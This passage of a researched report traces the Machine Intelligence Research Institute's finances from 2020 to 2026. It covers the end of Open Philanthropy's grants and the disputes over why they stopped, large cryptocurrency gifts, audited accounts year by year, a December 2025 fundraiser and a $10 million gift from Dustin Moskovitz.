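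In 2025 Muehlhauser, speaking for himself, responded to Yudkowsky's slogan that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. He wrote that since 2010 his own reasoning had led him to a similar view, that probably everyone would die or lose nearly all power if it were built under anything like current conditions. He was less sure after allowing for other people's opinions and the track record of similar predictions. He thought he and Yudkowsky differed mostly over how confident anyone can be about technologies that nobody yet understands.

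The Open Philanthropy official with the closest ties to MIRI wanted people who held Yudkowsky's position to argue it "loudly and repeatedly", because he saw the lack of political will as the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. But he thought public argument was a small part of the necessary work. Most concrete progress, such as export controls on advanced chips and the network of government AI safety institutes, had come from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. This gave him a reason to put most of his team's money elsewhere, even though he approved of MIRI's message.

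### The 2025 notice and the arguments since

On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy updated its announcement of the exits to say that Good Ventures would now consider recommendations on the moral status of digital minds. For the time being, Good Ventures was also open, case by case, to a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term strategy. The update did not mention MIRI or rationality community-building, and Open Philanthropy did not consider the change huge. The update makes Moskovitz's gift a few months later a little less surprising but doesn't explain it.

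People on both sides have since argued about Open Philanthropy's attitude to MIRI without settling why the grants stopped. After Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, Rob Bensinger, who has worked on communications at MIRI, criticised Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people" for playing down their fears to avoid looking alarmist. Buck Shlegeris, a former MIRI researcher who runs Redwood Research, an AI safety group that Open Philanthropy has funded, replied that Bensinger hardly knew the people he was describing. Bensinger apologised for sounding harsher than he had intended. Habryka thought Shlegeris was defending the wrong people, since most of those he had in mind no longer worked at Open Philanthropy.

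In the same reply, Shlegeris wrote that he had taken part in many discussions of whether it was better for MIRI to have more influence or less. He thought the main argument for less was that MIRI was wrong about the risk in ways that led to unpersuasive arguments and bad recommendations, and that it was in some ways bad at communicating. He did not think the main argument was that MIRI spoke openly about high risk. Grantmakers who shared his opinion would have a straightforward reason not to fund MIRI's newer work, but Shlegeris did not attribute it to them.

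An older explanation, that Open Philanthropy worried about its reputation, reappeared in the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. One commenter had heard a rumour that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks when Open Philanthropy's staff interviewed them about funding AI research, and that the staff then wanted people to think Open Philanthropy didn't take MIRI seriously. The commenter thought the 2016 grant supported this, because Open Philanthropy had chosen its size partly as a signal. Another commenter said the broader picture of the staff didn't match their attitudes at the time. Even if the rumour is true, the worry did not prevent three further, larger grants. To explain why support ended, it would need to have grown again by 2022, and there is no evidence that it did.

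Yudkowsky remembered staff telling him which beliefs MIRI should address if it wanted money, but another reply in that discussion makes his recollection harder to interpret. A researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, another grantee, remembered asking someone at Open Philanthropy for an opinion and getting no answer, because the staff did not want grantees to adapt to their views. Both memories could be accurate if different staff handled such questions differently. Yudkowsky's account deserves some weight as the only first-hand report about MIRI's own chances, but it comes from one side of the conversation.

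Karnofsky's reply is better evidence about early 2022 than anything Moskovitz or Habryka wrote, because Karnofsky was in charge then, although he described a general attitude rather than a decision about MIRI. Moskovitz is the best source on his own reasons in 2024. Habryka's second-hand reports are also useful for that later period, since staff confirmed part of what he had heard. The rumour about the academics deserves very little weight, as does any guess about MIRI from someone who saw neither an application nor a decision.

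## MIRI's income, spending and reserves from 2020 to 2026

In May 2021, less than a year before Open Philanthropy's last grant was due to run out, MIRI announced two gifts that would fund much of its work over the next four years. An anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave 3,001 MKR, voting tokens in the cryptocurrency project MakerDAO, which MIRI sold for $15,592,829. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, unexpectedly gave 1,050 ETH, Ethereum's own currency, worth $4,378,159.

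Together the gifts were worth about 2.6 times the 2020 grant. They would have covered about 3.7 years of MIRI's spending at its 2022 rate of $5.4 million a year.

MIRI couldn't spend the whole windfall on a quick expansion, because the anonymous donor allowed it to use at most $2.5 million in each calendar year from 2021 to 2024 and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025. On its own, this gift provided less per year than the Open Philanthropy grant, which had averaged $3.85 million. Buterin's gift had no announced limit, and if MIRI had spread it evenly over 2022, 2023 and 2024, the two gifts together would have provided $3.96 million a year, slightly more than the grant.

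MIRI's later accounts match the schedule. The balance that MIRI had to hold for future years fell by exactly $2.5 million in both 2023 and 2024, and reached zero in 2025. Each balance is about $492,000 higher than the sale price implies, probably because MIRI recorded the tokens at their value when it received them and then sold them for less. Intellispect, a website that republishes charities' tax data, lists a loss of $495,133 on asset sales for 2021.

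### The accounts year by year

In the table below, the figures for 2019 to 2021 come from MIRI's annual public tax returns (Form 990), as collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Later figures come from the annual audits by outside accountants that MIRI publishes. Those for 2022 and 2023 are from its *Independent Auditor's Report* (2024), those for 2024 from its *Financial Statements* (2025), and those for 2025 from its *Financial Statements* of July 2026. Net assets are what MIRI owned minus what it owed. They are a good approximation of its reserves, though they include office equipment and some money donors gave for other projects.

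| Year | Gifts and grants | Total revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $4.55m | $4.76m | $6.05m | $8.62m |
| 2020 | $7.63m | $7.84m | $7.72m | $9.56m |
| 2021 | $25.77m | $25.56m | $6.81m | $29.61m |
| 2022 | $1.60m | −$0.49m | $5.36m | $23.76m |
| 2023 | $1.20m | $3.00m | $7.10m | $19.66m |
| 2024 | $0.60m | $2.07m | $6.48m | $15.24m |
| 2025 | $2.29m | $4.58m | $7.66m | $12.37m |

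Revenue is negative in 2022 because MIRI's investments lost $2.4 million in value that year, and the auditors counted the loss even though MIRI hadn't sold the investments. Form 990 counts gains and losses only on a sale, so the tax return for the same year reports revenue of $1.91 million. The gifts-and-grants column excludes investment gains and losses, so it is the better guide to how much donors gave.

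In 2020 and 2021 MIRI spent an average of $7.26 million a year, very close to what it had forecast when it announced the 2020 grant. Spending fell by a fifth in 2022, after MIRI began winding down its 2017 research programme. The cost of premises alone fell from $1.07 million in 2021 to about $300,000.

At the end of 2021, around the time a renewal would have come up, MIRI had $29.6 million. Donors had restricted about $14 million of that, nearly all of it the part of the MKR gift that MIRI couldn't use yet. The other $15.6 million would last almost three years at the 2022 rate of spending, and MIRI aims to hold two years' worth. A fifth grant on the same terms as the fourth would have covered 2022 and 2023. MIRI paid for both years without one and had $19.7 million left.

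Without the 2021 gifts, MIRI would have had about $9.6 million at the end of 2021. Its net assets shrank by almost $10 million over the next two years, so it would have run out of money around the end of 2023 unless it had cut its spending further or found other donors.

### Four years of spending the reserves

Gifts and grants covered 17% of MIRI's expenses in 2023 and 9% in 2024. Even those percentages overstate the funding for MIRI's own work, because most of the grant money passed through MIRI to AI Impacts. Changes in the restricted balances imply that $921,000 of the $922,000 in grants MIRI recorded in 2023 was for AI Impacts, as was $310,000 of the $422,000 in 2024. That leaves less than $300,000 a year in new gifts and grants for MIRI's own work. In 2019, before the largest Open Philanthropy grant, gifts and grants totaled $4.5 million.

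MIRI's investments brought in more than its donors did. They earned about $1.5 million in 2023 and $1.4 million in 2024, which together more than made up for the losses of 2022. MIRI met the rest of its costs from savings, and its cash fell from $13.7 million at the end of 2022 to $2.2 million at the end of 2024. In 2025 it also sold $5.7 million of its investments. From 2022 to 2025 MIRI spent $26.6 million and its net assets fell by $17.2 million, so reserves covered nearly two-thirds of its spending.

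In December 2024, MIRI projected that it would spend $5.6 million that year and finish with $16 million in reserves. The audit puts spending at $6.48 million and net assets at $15.2 million. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), its Form 990 for 2024, puts spending at $6.51 million. The difference between the audit and the tax return matches the $27,580 in investment fees, which the auditors subtracted from investment income instead of counting as an expense.

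MIRI doesn't seem to have explained the larger gap of about $900,000. During 2024 it used about $561,000 of the money donors had given for AI Impacts, which would account for more than half of the gap if the projection covered only MIRI's own work. But the figures for earlier years in the same statement match MIRI's full accounts, and its reserves were also lower than forecast, so MIRI may simply have spent more than it expected. Its next December forecast, $7.1 million for 2025, was also below the audited figure of $7.66 million, so the audited figures are the more reliable ones.

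By then MIRI had shifted its spending toward outreach. In 2022 it spent $3.6 million on research and less than $200,000 on outreach. In 2025, after its turn to public communication and policy, it spent $3.8 million on outreach and $1.8 million on research, a category that now included most of its policy work. Its advertising spending rose from $250 in 2024 to $350,309 in 2025. Much of this effort went into *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky's book about the danger of superintelligence, which brought MIRI up to $378,000 in sales and royalties but cost far more to produce and promote. The last of the anonymous donor's 2021 gift also became available in 2025, so money given when MIRI was a research institute helped pay for its campaign.

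### The December 2025 fundraiser

By late 2025 MIRI's reserves no longer met its own standard of two years' spending. It expected to end the year with about $10 million (MIRI, 2025). Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million, so it needed $16 million to meet that standard and set out to raise the other $6 million. It also set a stretch target of $10 million, which would allow faster hiring and more new projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had promised to match the first $1.6 million in donations, leaving $4.4 million to come from individual donors.

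Donors gave $1,802,437, or 41% of that. With the full match, the total was $3,402,437. MIRI estimated that it had about 350 donors, 195 of them new, though the 155 who had given before supplied 62% of the money. The campaign raised only $515,000 before 25 December, and then $582,000 on the last day of the year. MIRI thought a fall in cryptocurrency prices might have held back some of its usual supporters.

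MIRI called this its most successful fundraiser ever, but Open Philanthropy had given $4.38 million in 2020, more than twice as much as all 350 donors combined. Judging by this fundraiser, small donors could not replace a funder of that size.

The forecast of $10 million in reserves is consistent with the audited $12.4 million because the forecast assumed no further gifts, while the audit includes the December donations. The audit probably leaves out most or all of the matching money. MIRI recorded only $2.29 million in gifts and grants in all of 2025, too little to include both the donations and a $1.6 million match, so it presumably counted the match in 2026.

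### $12.9 million in early 2026

In January 2026 an anonymous donor approached MIRI and offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser. The offer brought the total to $6.3 million, slightly above the target. The donor is probably the "different anonymous Ethereum cryptocurrency investor in 2026" listed among the largest contributors on MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page.

Shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. His gift was 30% larger than the 2020 grant and came after MIRI had received the amount it asked for. MIRI wrote that the fundraiser and the two gifts had roughly tripled its reserves. That is slightly high, since adding $16.3 million to the $10 million MIRI had expected to hold gives $26.3 million, about 2.6 times as much. If MIRI spent $8 million a year, this would last more than three years.

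In its announcement, MIRI thanks Moskovitz by name but does not say why he gave the money, or whether he gave it personally, through Good Ventures or on the recommendation of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. No statement about the gift from Moskovitz, Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving has been found.

MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated on 30 April 2026, credits Open Philanthropy with $15.9 million in total. The four general-support grants account for $14.6 million of this, so the total cannot include the $10 million gift. This is weak evidence that the gift was a personal donation. But the list has no entry for Moskovitz or Good Ventures either, and it names only donors who wish to be recognised, so MIRI may just have left the gift out. MIRI plans to publish its 2026 accounts in late 2027, but they may not show who gave the money, since its audits don't normally name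 donors.

Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times report from November on Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic, which was expected to be worth billions when the company went public. According to the report, he had repeatedly written on social media that Anthropic, and AI generally, was advancing too quickly for society to control. The passage Jacobine quotes doesn't mention MIRI and appeared months after the gift, though someone with that worry could well want to support MIRI.

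MIRI does not appear to have launched another fundraiser since. In early November 2026, its latest posts were about the public debate over slowing AI down, China's statements on AI governance, a new channel for AI news and a giveaway of 1,000 copies of the book.

### What the accounts leave open

The accounts show that MIRI could do without a new Open Philanthropy grant in 2022, 2023 and 2024, but it could still have used one. With another $7.7 million, it could have hired sooner after 2023 or put off the 2025 fundraiser by about a year. MIRI's savings also do not explain why Open Philanthropy had not resumed its support by the end of 2025, when MIRI was publicly asking for money.

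MIRI's accounts don't show whether it applied for another grant. MIRI held no public fundraiser in 2022 or 2023, but it attributed $135,000 of its costs to fundraising in 2022 and $158,000 in 2023. Almost all of the 2023 amount was staff pay and benefits, so someone at MIRI was spending time on donors when a renewal would have been under discussion. That work could have included an approach to Open Philanthropy, or it could have been limited to thanking existing supporters and raising money for AI Impacts.
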